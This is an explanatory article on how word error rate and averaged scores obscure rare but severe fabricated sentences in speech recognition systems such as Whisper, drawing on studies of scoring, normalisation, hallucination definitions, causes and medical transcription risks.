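# How average error scores hide rare, severe fabrications in speech recognition and other AI models

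## How speech transcripts are scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. People use it to dictate messages, caption television and keep written records of meetings and medical appointments. Developers and buyers compare ASR systems mainly by word error rate (WER), which is roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong over a set of test recordings. WER is an aggregate score that combines the errors from thousands of sentences into one number and counts every wrong word equally. A system that fairly often confuses "a" with "the" can therefore get the same score as one that is better with small words but occasionally writes a sentence that nobody spoke. Such an invented sentence is called a fabrication or, in most papers, a "hallucination". Developers also use averages to summarize the performance of chatbots and other general-purpose language models,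 so the same problem may affect their scores.

### Lining up two texts

Scoring takes two texts. The *reference* is a transcript that people have made or checked and that counts as correct. The *hypothesis* is the system's own transcript. A program lines them up word by word in whatever way needs the fewest edits. An edit is a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a word missing from the hypothesis) or an insertion (an extra word in the hypothesis). With S, D and I for the number of each, and N for the number of words in the reference:

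WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "please send the report on Monday" and the system writes "please send a report Monday morning".

| Reference | please | send | the | report | on | Monday | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | please | send | a | report | – | Monday | morning |
| Edit | | | S | | D | | I |

Three edits over six reference words give a WER of 50%. Three is the minimum, but a second alignment also achieves it. That alignment pairs "on" with "Monday" and "Monday" with "morning", so the same transcript now contains only three substitutions. Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) note in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* that, in general, all alignments with the fewest edits have the same total, but the split into the three kinds of error can vary.

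Trying every alignment of a long text would take far too long, so programs build the answer up from shorter pieces. Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the hypothesis. If one side is empty, the answer is just the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + c

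Here c is 0 if word i of the reference and word j of the hypothesis match, and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The last value the program computes is the total for both full texts, known as the Levenshtein distance.

WER is expressed as a percentage but has no upper limit, because extra words add to the errors without adding to N. If someone says "call me" and the system writes "call me when you get home", the four insertions over two reference words give a WER of 200%. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes that the rate passes 100% whenever insertions outnumber correctly recognised words. This can happen across whole test sets. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's widely used recogniser Whisper, reported 225.8% for a small version of the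 model on Mongolian and 128.4% for a large one.

A blank transcript has an error rate of exactly 100%, because every reference word counts as a deletion. It can therefore score better than a long fabrication. Moore and Li (2026) got this 100% score in *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* when one of their models produced only empty output on two Tibetan test sets.

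Because the program counts words, its error count can differ a good deal from the number of mistakes a listener would find. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". The usual calculation counts this single mishearing as three errors, one substitution and two insertions, but the study counted it as one.

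The distortion can also go the other way, as researchers have known since the 1980s. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett passed on a warning from Hunt, who had simulated recognisers with known error rates, using eight-word sentences and a 1,000-word vocabulary. For a very bad recogniser, with a true insertion rate of 100% and a true deletion rate of 26.9%, the alignment found only 73.2% insertions and 0.16% deletions. This happens because the scoring program looks for the alignment with the fewest edits. An extra word and a missing word count as two edits if they stay separate but only one if the program pairs them as a substitution. Some extra words also match the reference by chance. For the best recognisers of the time, the effect was negligible (2.46% insertions against a true 2.54%).

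Hunt's bad case is extreme, but the same mechanism applies to a short stretch of bad output inside a good transcript. When a fabricated sentence replaces a real one, the scoring counts it mostly as substitutions, just as it counts ordinary mishearings. Von Neumann and colleagues conclude that word-level counts alone cannot reliably show whether a system missed speech or wrote text where there was none.

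### Pooling and averaging

A test set holds hundreds or thousands of separate recordings, called utterances, and there are two common ways to turn them into one figure. Pooling adds up all the edits and divides by all the reference words. The alternative is to work out a rate for each utterance and take the mean. With e for the edits in an utterance, N for its reference words and n utterances in all:

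pooled WER = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

mean WER = (e₁/N₁ + e₂/N₂ + … + eₙ/Nₙ) / n

Moore and Li explain that pooling gives each word equal weight, while averaging gives each utterance equal weight. The results can differ enormously. For example, suppose a test set contains the two-word "call me" with its four insertions and a 98-word utterance with two errors. Pooling gives 6 errors in 100 words, or 6%, while averaging the two rates, 200% and 2%, gives 101%. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell that one transcript was nearly perfect and the other mostly invented.

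Word error rate (WER) is usually pooled across utterances. The benchmark paper *AfriSwitch* (2026), on African speakers who switch between languages, pools so that long utterances do not lose weight relative to short ones. *Political corpus creation through automatic speech recognition on EU debates* (2023) instead averages over sentences, but both papers call the result WER. An older slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *ASR Metrics*, lists the pooled rate and a "Mean Story Word Error Rate" separately.

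*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) publicly ranks 86 systems by their average WER across data sets. In the English ranking, one data set has about five hours of audiobook recordings and another has 100 hours of financial meetings.

### What normalisation removes

Before aligning anything, scorers clean up both texts, a step known as normalisation. Otherwise "Monday," with a comma and "monday" without one would count as different words. Radford and colleagues wrote the rules that many later studies borrow. For English, their program:

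- deletes anything in brackets or parentheses, along with "uh", "um", "hmm" and a few similar sounds
- expands contractions and strips most punctuation and symbols
- turns number words into digits, so that "ten thousand dollars" becomes "$10000"
- changes British spellings to American ones

On several data sets these rules cut WER by up to 50%, usually because of a quirk in how the reference was typed. Radford and colleagues found the rules by reviewing cases where plain WER was unfair to Whisper, and they warn that the rules may suit Whisper's writing style better than other systems' styles. Other languages get only a basic version that doesn't handle numbers.

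How much to remove before scoring is a matter of judgement. *Adapting an ASR Foundation Model for Spoken Language Assessment* (2023) gives the example of a learner who says "he bought um twenty ga- games", which the recogniser writes as "He bought um 20 games." If only case and punctuation are removed, the WER is 33%. Under the Whisper rules, it is zero. Zero seems right for someone who wants to know what the learner bought, but wrong for an examiner assessing the learner's fluency. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, a study of live dictation, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) leave numbers as the system wrote them because the text goes straight into the user's message.

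The rules can also produce high error scores for transcripts that any reader would accept. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) reports examples from Whisper's English normaliser. The transcript "It's 12:25" had a WER of 66% against the reference "It's twelve twenty-five". The transcript "100, 2, 1, 1" had a WER of 400% against the reference "One hundred, two, one, one", because the normaliser merged the reference into the single number 10211.

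Such cases are rare in most material, but numbers are common. Kacprzak and Fraś took parliamentary speeches with two correct transcripts, one using digits and the other number words, and scored one transcript against the other. Although no recogniser was involved, the WER was 0.98% for English speeches from the European Parliament and 2.17% for a Polish parliamentary set. The top three systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard scored 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52% in March 2026. Gaps that small are meaningful only if every system's output goes through the same normaliser, as it does on the leaderboard. Comparing WERs from two papers that cleaned their texts differently is much less reliable.

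### Why the field settled on it

WER became the standard measure largely through a series of American government tests. In the 1980s the defence research agency DARPA was funding several speech groups and wanted to compare them. Pallett, of the National Bureau of Standards (soon afterwards renamed NIST), described the difficulties. In the March 1987 tests, one laboratory's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the standard word list had one, and another's wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus". Each group also had its own scoring software. The bureau therefore gave every group the same recordings, standard spellings and scoring program. The June 1988 test used 300 sentences from twelve speakers.

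This arrangement let researchers track progress. According to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an article on the NIST tests, the lowest WER on radio and television news fell from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. More than twenty years later, WER was still the primary metric in NIST's *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, written for a contest on languages with little training data.

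Once a reference exists, WER takes very little computation, and the same two texts under the same rules always give the same score. Scores that compare meaning usually rely on a trained neural network, and von Neumann and colleagues point out that these scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same network. WER is also easy to interpret in at least one setting. If a person is going to correct the transcript at a keyboard, the number of edits is a fair estimate of the work. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017), a paper on captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, reports that some researchers think this is the only setting WER really suits. A deaf viewer reading live captions doesn't correct them and can't check them against the sound.

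Researchers still habitually use WER despite such objections. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (which has the same title as the dictation study), informally surveyed papers from Interspeech, a large annual conference on speech research. They found 305 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mentioned ASR and reported performance. Of these, 86.6% used WER, and 180 used no other metric. The next most common metric, at 35%, was character error rate, which is the same calculation done on letters.

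### The price of a word

WER doesn't measure how bad an error is. Cheng and colleagues list some one-word errors in transcripts of a passage that many speakers had read aloud. One error turned "go meet" into "go to meet", and another turned a plastic snake into a plastic snack. Both transcripts have a WER of 1.4%. WER also doesn't depend on whether errors are scattered or bunched together. Mansoor and colleagues imagine a dictated message with eleven sentences of about equal length and a WER of 9%. Every eleventh word could be wrong, which is irritating but easy to spot. Or one sentence could be missing and the other ten perfect, and someone rereading the message might never notice the gap.

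A worse error can get a better score. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a score that counts only errors that affect meaning, gives an example from a recorded TED talk. The speaker said, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One commercial system left out "not", reversing the speaker's meaning. That is one deletion in twelve words, a WER of 8.33%. A second system kept every word but added "Uh, well" at the start. Those two insertions gave it a WER of 16.67%.

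Anyone choosing by WER on this sentence would pick the first system. Normalisation only partly helps. Whisper's rules delete "uh" but keep "well", so the second transcript's WER would fall to 8.33%, the same as that of the transcript that lost the "not".

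## What counts as a fabrication and what makes one severe

In the TED talk example, one system invented a harmless "Uh, well", while the other did more damage without inventing anything. Whether a system invented text is therefore separate from how much the error matters, though papers on speech recognition often discuss both under the word "hallucination".

### Three working definitions

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, count a transcript as a hallucination if it is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said. In one of their examples, a reader says that Captain Lake did not look at all like a London dandy, and the recogniser writes several lines of dialogue about someone called Annabel. To find such cases automatically, they look for transcripts that meet three conditions:

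- a WER above 30%
- a cosine similarity to the reference below 0.2 (this score is near 1 for texts with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones)
- a perplexity below 200 (perplexity is a language model's measure of how unlikely a text is, so fluent text scores low)

They chose these cut-offs by looking at the errors in their own data.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrications by sound instead of meaning. Its annotators listened to recorded company earnings calls and marked any part of a transcript with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. The marked text didn't have to be fluent, and it could be a single word in an otherwise correct transcript. They checked each transcript against the recording rather than the reference transcript, which they often found to be wrong.

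A third definition, which needs no listener, comes from *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (McCann Ramirez, Chkhetiani and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the speech recognition company AssemblyAI. The paper counts runs of N or more wrong words in a row, and its main results use N = 5. A run of insertions or substitutions is a fabrication, and a run of deletions is an omission. The paper's "hallucination rate" includes both.

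The definitions disagree on some awkward cases:

| Case | Fluent but unrelated (Frieske and Shi) | No match in sound (Barański and colleagues) | Five wrong words in a row (McCann Ramirez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for watching" over silence | Yes | Yes | No, it has only four words |
| A spoken phrase repeated many times | No, a separate "oscillation" | Separate "looping" tag | Yes |
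| A misheard drug name | No | No | No |
| A lost "not" | No | No | No |
| A long omission | Usually not | No | An omission, so also a "hallucination" |

When a model transcribes silence as "Thank you for watching", the output fits Frieske and Shi's written definition, but their automatic test can't score it because silence has no reference words and calculating WER would mean dividing by zero. Loops, in which the model repeats a phrase, fall outside their definition because the output still contains what the speaker said, so it stays similar to the reference transcript. Barański and colleagues have an extra tag, "looping hallucination", for a repeated phrase that nobody said even once. Their annotators can't mark omissions because the missing words don't appear in the output.

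The line between a bad mishearing and a fabrication is also less clear than the table suggests. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the speaker compares a tiger's roar to the "full voiced roar of a lion". The recogniser wrote "the general war is not the 1st word of alien". The language model that classified transcripts for the study labelled this one a hallucination. But "alien" probably comes from "a lion" and "war" from "roar", so a person checking for matching sounds might call much of it misheard.

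Rules based on word overlap can mistake small errors for fabrications. Sayed and colleagues tried an automatic rule that flags a transcript mainly when none of its four-word sequences appear in the reference. It flagged 185 transcripts from one recogniser and 116 from another, but the language model classified only 1 and 8 of these, respectively, as fluent fabrications. In a short sentence, one wrong word can affect every four-word sequence. For example, "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna" was flagged because the recogniser wrote "pay" for "paid". Requiring five wrong words in a row avoids this problem, but it can miss a fabricated sentence if one word in the middle matches the reference.

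The sound-based definition, which counts text as fabricated if it has no counterpart in the audio, handles these cases best, although it requires people to listen. It treats omissions and loops of spoken words as separate failures. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, calls a drug name "hallucinated" if it comes from someone talking in the background. Under the sound-based definition, this isn't a fabrication, because the name was audible and the recogniser attributed it to the wrong conversation.

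### Recordings with no speech

Fabrication rates depend on what researchers count, even for recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is blank and any text is wrong. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise, and it produced text for 99.97% of them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% for the same model and data set, counting only text that remained after Whisper's built-in filter for non-speech.

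The fabrication rate can also depend on whether punctuation counts as output. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the clips, but the rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts.

Much of this text is trivial. In Wang and colleagues' test, large-v3 transcribed 55.2% of the clips as "so". Only 8.5% of the fabrications were longer than five tokens (words or parts of words). A system can therefore have a fabrication rate near 100% while mostly adding filler words.

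### Severity is a separate question

Severity is how much harm or misunderstanding an error would cause a reader. A stray "so" over traffic noise causes almost none. Jiang and colleagues give a much more severe example, in which a patient describes a dull ache in the right ankle. In the transcript of a noisy version of the recording, the complaint is followed by a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. Software that writes a medical note from this transcript could record a symptom and a medicine that the patient never mentioned.

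The length of a fabrication is a poor guide to its severity. "Yes" was a common fabrication for six of the seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues studied. It's harmless as a filler but could be dangerous as the answer to a question about allergies. They had a language model grade the fabrications, and it rated most as minor or severe and the fewest as moderate.

Some of the most dangerous errors aren't fabrications. The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits American hospitals, describes a patient whose dictated discharge summary listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. A rehabilitation hospital gave the wrong dose, and the patient died. Speech recognition may not have been the only cause, because the discharging hospital had sent the dictation abroad for editing and a nurse relied on the summary instead of the proper medication documents.

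Drug names are another risk. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* describes a record that listed an allergy to Xopenex, an asthma drug, after someone dictated "sulfa" and then "next". In another case, a doctor who wanted prochlorperazine ordered the chemotherapy drug procarbazine by picking the wrong item from a list in the dictation software, so the software may have recognised the spoken name correctly.

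Small changes to numbers, units and times can also matter. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, a patient who can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless becomes one who can climb "three or four steps", and intense pain for "two hours" becomes pain for "two days". The second change could make an urgent case look less urgent. According to a 2026 review, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, medical systems still make significant errors with drug names, measurements, negation, and left and right.

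Most errors in medical dictation are much less serious. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) examined 217 notes and found an error rate of 7.4% before editing. Only 5.7% of those errors were clinically significant.

Judging how severe an error is requires knowing its context. For *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians rated errors in transcripts of medical conversations. In one transcript, which had a WER of 11.8%, the recogniser had turned "not throat" into "not so", so the patient no longer clearly denied a throat symptom. The clinicians rated the impact as significant. They found no clinical impact in another transcript with a WER of 33.3%, where "sitting" had replaced "feeling" but the rest of the conversation made the meaning clear.

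Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade the finished medical notes from 1 (could lead directly to harm) to 5 (matched the facts on every safety-critical point). Adding steady background noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes that scored 1 or 2. Another language model had written the notes, so some of the harm may have come from how that model handled small transcription errors.

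### Why recognisers write what nobody said

Whisper and many similar systems have two main parts. An encoder turns the sound into a numerical representation, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step, the decoder estimates:

P(next token | tokens so far, audio)

When speech is clear, the audio largely determines the transcript. When the audio is silent or unclear, the decoder depends more on the tokens it has already produced and on patterns from its training text, much like an ordinary language model continuing a passage. OpenAI's *Whisper* model card offers a similar hypothesis, that the models combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

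A model's attention weights, which show how heavily it draws on each part of its input, give some support for this. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) compares a correct and a fabricated transcript from the speech model Voxtral-3B. The weights in one part of the model moved forward through the recording as the correct transcript progressed, but stayed near the beginning of the recording for the fabricated one.

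The decoder may write text even when its internal state contains enough information to detect that nobody is speaking. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate speech from non-speech using the internal state of Whisper's decoder, although Whisper confidently wrote text for both. Whisper's built-in filter also relies on the decoder. By default, it rejects a clip when the decoder estimates a probability above 0.6 that the clip contains no speech.

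Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested whether changing the internal state of Whisper's decoder would reduce fabrications. They compared the decoder's state on clips where Whisper had fabricated text with its state on clips Whisper had correctly left blank, then removed the main differences as the model ran. Averaged over three model sizes and three sets of non-speech clips, the fabrication rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. But with this change, large-v3 rejected 9.69% of real speech clips in a validation set. A version that changed the decoder's state only when Whisper had already rated a clip as likely non-speech rejected 1.85% of them.

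Each layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 attention heads, components that draw on different parts of the preceding text. When Wang and colleagues switched off three of them in every layer, the fabrication rate on city noise fell from 99.97% to 24.10%. Switching off a fourth as well raised the rate to 28.91%, so the effects didn't simply add up.

Systems with less powerful decoders tend to produce text less often when the audio contains no speech. Wang and colleagues also tested a recogniser that uses CTC, a method that labels each short slice of audio with a piece of text or a blank, without looking back at the text so far. It produced text for only 13.52% of the city noise clips. McCann Ramirez and colleagues found a similar gap on 200 clips of other background noise. Their own system, which has a smaller decoder than Whisper's, produced text for 10.5% of the clips, while Whisper and Nvidia's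 Canary produced text for all of them. The researchers also credit their filtering of bad training transcripts, so the decoder may explain only part of the difference.

A speech recogniser that loses information about the audio doesn't necessarily produce a fluent fabrication. When Sayed and colleagues bypassed the last stage of the encoder in two recognisers with fairly simple decoders, they got mostly garbled fragments and repetition. Their language model judge labelled none of the 354 outputs from this and related tests as fluent fabrications. A stronger decoder might have turned the same poor signal into plausible sentences, but they didn't test one.

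Evidence on whether larger speech models fabricate more is mixed. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that they do, because learned language patterns influence their output more strongly. Some of Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's results fit this. On one set of environmental sounds, the small, medium and large versions of Whisper had fabrication rates of 23.50%, 26.50% and 44.25%, but on another set, the medium version had the highest rate.

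*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found a different pattern after masking 30% of the audio in speech recordings. Whisper-small added 51,797 words, most of them in repetition loops, while Whisper-large-v3 added 10,365. Qwen3-1.7B, which uses a full language model as its decoder, added only 1,353. The two versions of Granite-Speech also have a language model decoder but compress the audio heavily first, and they added 7,689 and 10,187. The amount of detail about the sound that reaches the decoder may therefore matter as much as the decoder's size.

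### Where the stock phrases come from

Whisper often fabricates the same phrases. Zolkepli merged public lists of its fabrications into a collection of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". On 4,421 clips without speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in the collection.

Many of these phrases look like the captions at the end of online videos. Whisper learned from a huge collection of audio with transcripts that nobody had checked carefully. If a video's last caption stays on screen while music plays, the training data pairs that caption with music, and the model can learn to write it for similar sounds. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check this directly.

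Frieske and Shi tested the general idea on a smaller scale. They added 10,000 recordings with the wrong transcripts to about 104,000 correctly labelled ones from audiobooks and trained several models. When many different recordings shared a few wrong transcripts, the model often copied those transcripts into its output. This case is the closest match to a stock caption over music. When every wrong transcript was different, the model became more likely to write new, unrelated text for noisy test audio. Its average WER rose only from 11.4% to 13.9%. A burst of noise at the start of a recording triggered fabrications, while noise throughout mainly caused mishearings.

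Newer models may learn to fabricate in the same ways from older models' transcripts. OpenAI trained large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed, and other developers also use Whisper's transcripts as training data. Zolkepli argues that filtering out the obvious fabrications doesn't solve the problem, because the training data then has no examples where the correct transcript is blank. This is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test other developers' models trained this way. Wang and colleagues cite evidence against it from one such model, Distil-Whisper, whose developers found that it fabricated less than Whisper on long recordings.

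Training on non-speech clips with blank transcripts reduces fabrication, but it can also teach a model to ignore real speech. When Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's whole decoder this way, fabrications nearly disappeared, but the word error rate (WER) on ordinary speech rose to 100%. Retraining only three attention heads reduced the fabrication rate to 15.51% with almost no change in WER.

Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of the stock phrases to the training data, so that the model had examples where "thank you for watching" was the correct transcript. In 31 of 33 comparisons, models trained with these recordings produced words for fewer speech-free clips than models trained without them. In 32 of the 33, they also recognised more of the phrases when a voice actually said them.

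## Fabricated sentences in Whisper transcripts

In tests, Whisper has invented text when given silence or traffic noise, but people mostly use it to transcribe speech. *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), was the first large outside study of how often Whisper fabricates text when transcribing speech. In spring 2023, they found fabrications in about 1% of transcripts of short interview clips. Many were whole sentences added to the end of an otherwise accurate transcript.

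### Running the same recordings twice

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that results from brain injury, often a stroke, and makes it harder to speak. The 437 participants talked in English about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. AphasiaBank already had human transcripts to compare with Whisper's. It licenses its audio only for research, so Whisper was probably not trained on these recordings.

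Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments, each about one sentence long and averaging ten seconds. They sent every segment to OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, once in April 2023 and once in May. They specified only the language and left the other settings at their defaults, which should make Whisper's output almost the same each time. But they noticed that fabricated text often changed between runs, while the correctly transcribed parts stayed much the same.

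In one segment, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both Whisper runs began with "Take the bread and add butter", an ordinary mishearing. The first run then added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

The researchers used this instability to find fabrications. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more tokens than the reference contained. The researchers then reviewed these by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4% of all segments.

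That 1.4% is the share of segments that failed in at least one of two runs. The rate for a single transcription is about 1.2%, since the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with fabrications out of 26,280. These totals also imply that 125 segments failed in both runs and 62 in only one, so mostly the same recordings triggered fabrications, although the invented words varied.

Both percentages are probably too low, because the method misses several kinds of fabrication:

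- If Whisper invented the same text both times, the program saw no difference and passed over the segment. Stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" seem especially likely to repeat in this way.
- If a fabrication replaced a longer stretch of real speech, the transcript had fewer tokens than the reference, so the program ignored it.
- The researchers didn't count text in other languages, because checking it would have taken more resources. One such transcript repeated a phrase in Chinese and ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching".

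A low rate per ten-second segment can also mean several fabrications in a long recording. Each run produced an average of 156 fabrications in nearly 40 hours of audio, or about four an hour. If they occurred at random, about 98% of hour-long recordings would contain at least one.

This may help explain why some users report much higher rates. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, describe a University of Michigan researcher who found fabrications in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer who found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. These reports are anecdotal, and Whisper may behave differently on uncut recordings, but the reports don't contradict a rate of 1.2% per sentence.

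### What the invented text contained

Koenecke and colleagues sorted the fabrications into three broad categories of harm.

| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | Examples of what Whisper added |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A "terror knife" and several killings, after a boy takes an umbrella; a "blood-soaked stroller", after someone calls the fire department to rescue a father and a cat |
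| Made-up names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | "That's my daughter", after a girl asks her father to fetch Fluffy from a tree; a worker in "critical shock", after a mention of a firefighter |
| False authority, such as the voice of a video presenter | 8% | "Thank you for watching!", after Cinderella dances with the prince; a referral to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency, after a ball lands in a father's lap |

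Some transcripts belonged to more than one category. The 38% that belonged to at least one made up roughly 1 in 220 of all the transcripts. Many of the others contained loops or extra text that the researchers considered confusing but less directly harmful. One loop repeated Cinderella's arrival at the ball in her prettiest dress.

The 38% figure doesn't directly measure severity, because the researchers classified the text by its content and didn't test how it affected readers. They worry that invented links could help phishing attacks, and they count "Thank you for watching!" as harmful because it misrepresents who is speaking. But most people reading a transcript of a retold fairy tale would recognise that sign-off as a glitch. "That's my daughter" is less alarming than a mention of a terror knife, yet it's more likely to deceive someone because it fits the conversation.

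The harm a fabrication causes also depends on where the transcript is used. These speakers were mostly telling stories and answering routine questions, so an invented killing had few consequences. Koenecke and colleagues point out that the same sentence in the transcript of a prison phone call or a trial could count against a defendant. They also compare fabrications with ordinary mishearings. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can easily work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented sentence usually gives no clue to what was said or whether anyone spoke.

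### Speakers with aphasia

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia (92 of 5,335) and 1.2% of segments from the control group (95 of 7,805). A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. In a comparison of speakers of similar age, gender, race, education and first language, the rates were 1.8% and about 1.2%.

The researchers suspected that pauses were the cause, since Whisper often produces made-up text when the audio contains only background noise. Segments from speakers with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the control group.

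Within each group, though, pauses made much less difference. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with fabrications were 42.4% non-vocal on average, and those without were 40.6%. For the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%.

The study also used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the odds of a fabrication while holding the others constant. Leaving out the speaker's other characteristics, the fitted model was:

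log odds of fabrication = constant + 0.951 × non-vocal share + 0.056 × number of words + 0.368 × aphasia

Here the non-vocal share runs from 0 to 1, and aphasia is 1 for speakers who have it and 0 for everyone else. Raising the non-vocal share from 15% to 41%, the difference between the groups, multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Ten extra words multiply them by 1.75. Aphasia itself multiplies them by 1.44, though this estimate could be due to chance.

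Pauses therefore seem to explain only part of the gap. Speakers with aphasia still had more fabrications when the researchers also matched segments on speaking speed and non-vocal share. The paper gives the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but the correct figures are almost certainly 2% and 0.6%, because the comparison had only 2,352 segments and 0.02% of them would be less than one segment.

Koenecke and colleagues suggest that other people who pause often when they speak, such as the very elderly and people speaking a second language, could face the same problem. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The study also had only 27 African American participants, too few to determine whether fabrication rates differ by race.

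### Whether Whisper improved

In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 problem segments through Whisper again. Only 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The researchers attribute the drop to updates that OpenAI made in late November.

Luck can't explain most of this drop. Retesting only the cases that failed usually makes a system look better, because some of the original failures were bad luck. But in the spring, a segment that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. In December, the chance was 6%.

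It's less clear whether Whisper had improved on speech in general, because an update can fix old failures and introduce new ones. To check, the researchers reran 250 of the original 13,140 segments and found one fabrication that hadn't appeared in the spring. A speaker with aphasia had said little more than two names, and Whisper added a question about why friends would pair people up "to go see Dorothy Maxwell".

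One new fabrication in 250 segments is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 2%, so this sample can't show whether new fabrications were rarer than the old ones. The paper describes the sample as random, but 212 of the 250 segments came from speakers with aphasia, who supplied only 41% of the full set.

### Whether the problem was specific to OpenAI

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through six rival systems: two from Google and one each from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was, at the time, "an OpenAI-specific concern".

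The comparison was biased against Whisper because the researchers had chosen these segments for Whisper's failures on them. A rival that fabricated just as often, but on different recordings, could easily have shown no fabrications in this sample. For any one system, finding none in 187 segments is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, which is higher than Whisper's own. The researchers had run one of Google's systems on all 13,140 segments in April 2023, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but they report its result only for the 187.

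The six results together are more informative. If every rival had fabricated at Whisper's rate of 1.2%, they would have produced about 13 fabrications in total. The rivals as a group therefore probably fabricated less than Whisper on short interview clips. However, the results all come from the same 187 recordings, so they are weaker evidence than six separate tests.

The researchers thought that OpenAI's rivals might be making less use of recent advances in language modelling. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* casts doubt on this, suggesting that the competing systems were probably also "end-to-end", with a single model converting audio directly into text, a design that makes such fabrications more likely.

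HALAS, a later study of company earnings calls by Barański and colleagues, found that models from makers other than OpenAI also fabricate text.

### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but some hospitals and clinics adopted tools based on it anyway. According to Burke and Schellmann, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one such tool, made by Nabla, by October 2024. Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language and added software that summarises conversations. It estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

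The 1.2% rate from *Careless Whisper* does not show how many of those records contain fabrications, because Nabla had changed the model and medical visits differ from interviews about Cinderella. The company said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was working to mitigate the problem. But even a very low rate would affect many patients at this scale. If one visit in a thousand led to a fabrication, 7,000 of the 7 million records would contain one.

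Nabla required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but they couldn't check it against the recording because the tool erased the audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". A clinician who remembered the visit well might notice an invented illness, but a small change to a dose or a date would be harder to spot. Without the audio, outside researchers couldn't measure the fabrication rate from Nabla's stored records either.

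### Errors in the transcript and errors in the note

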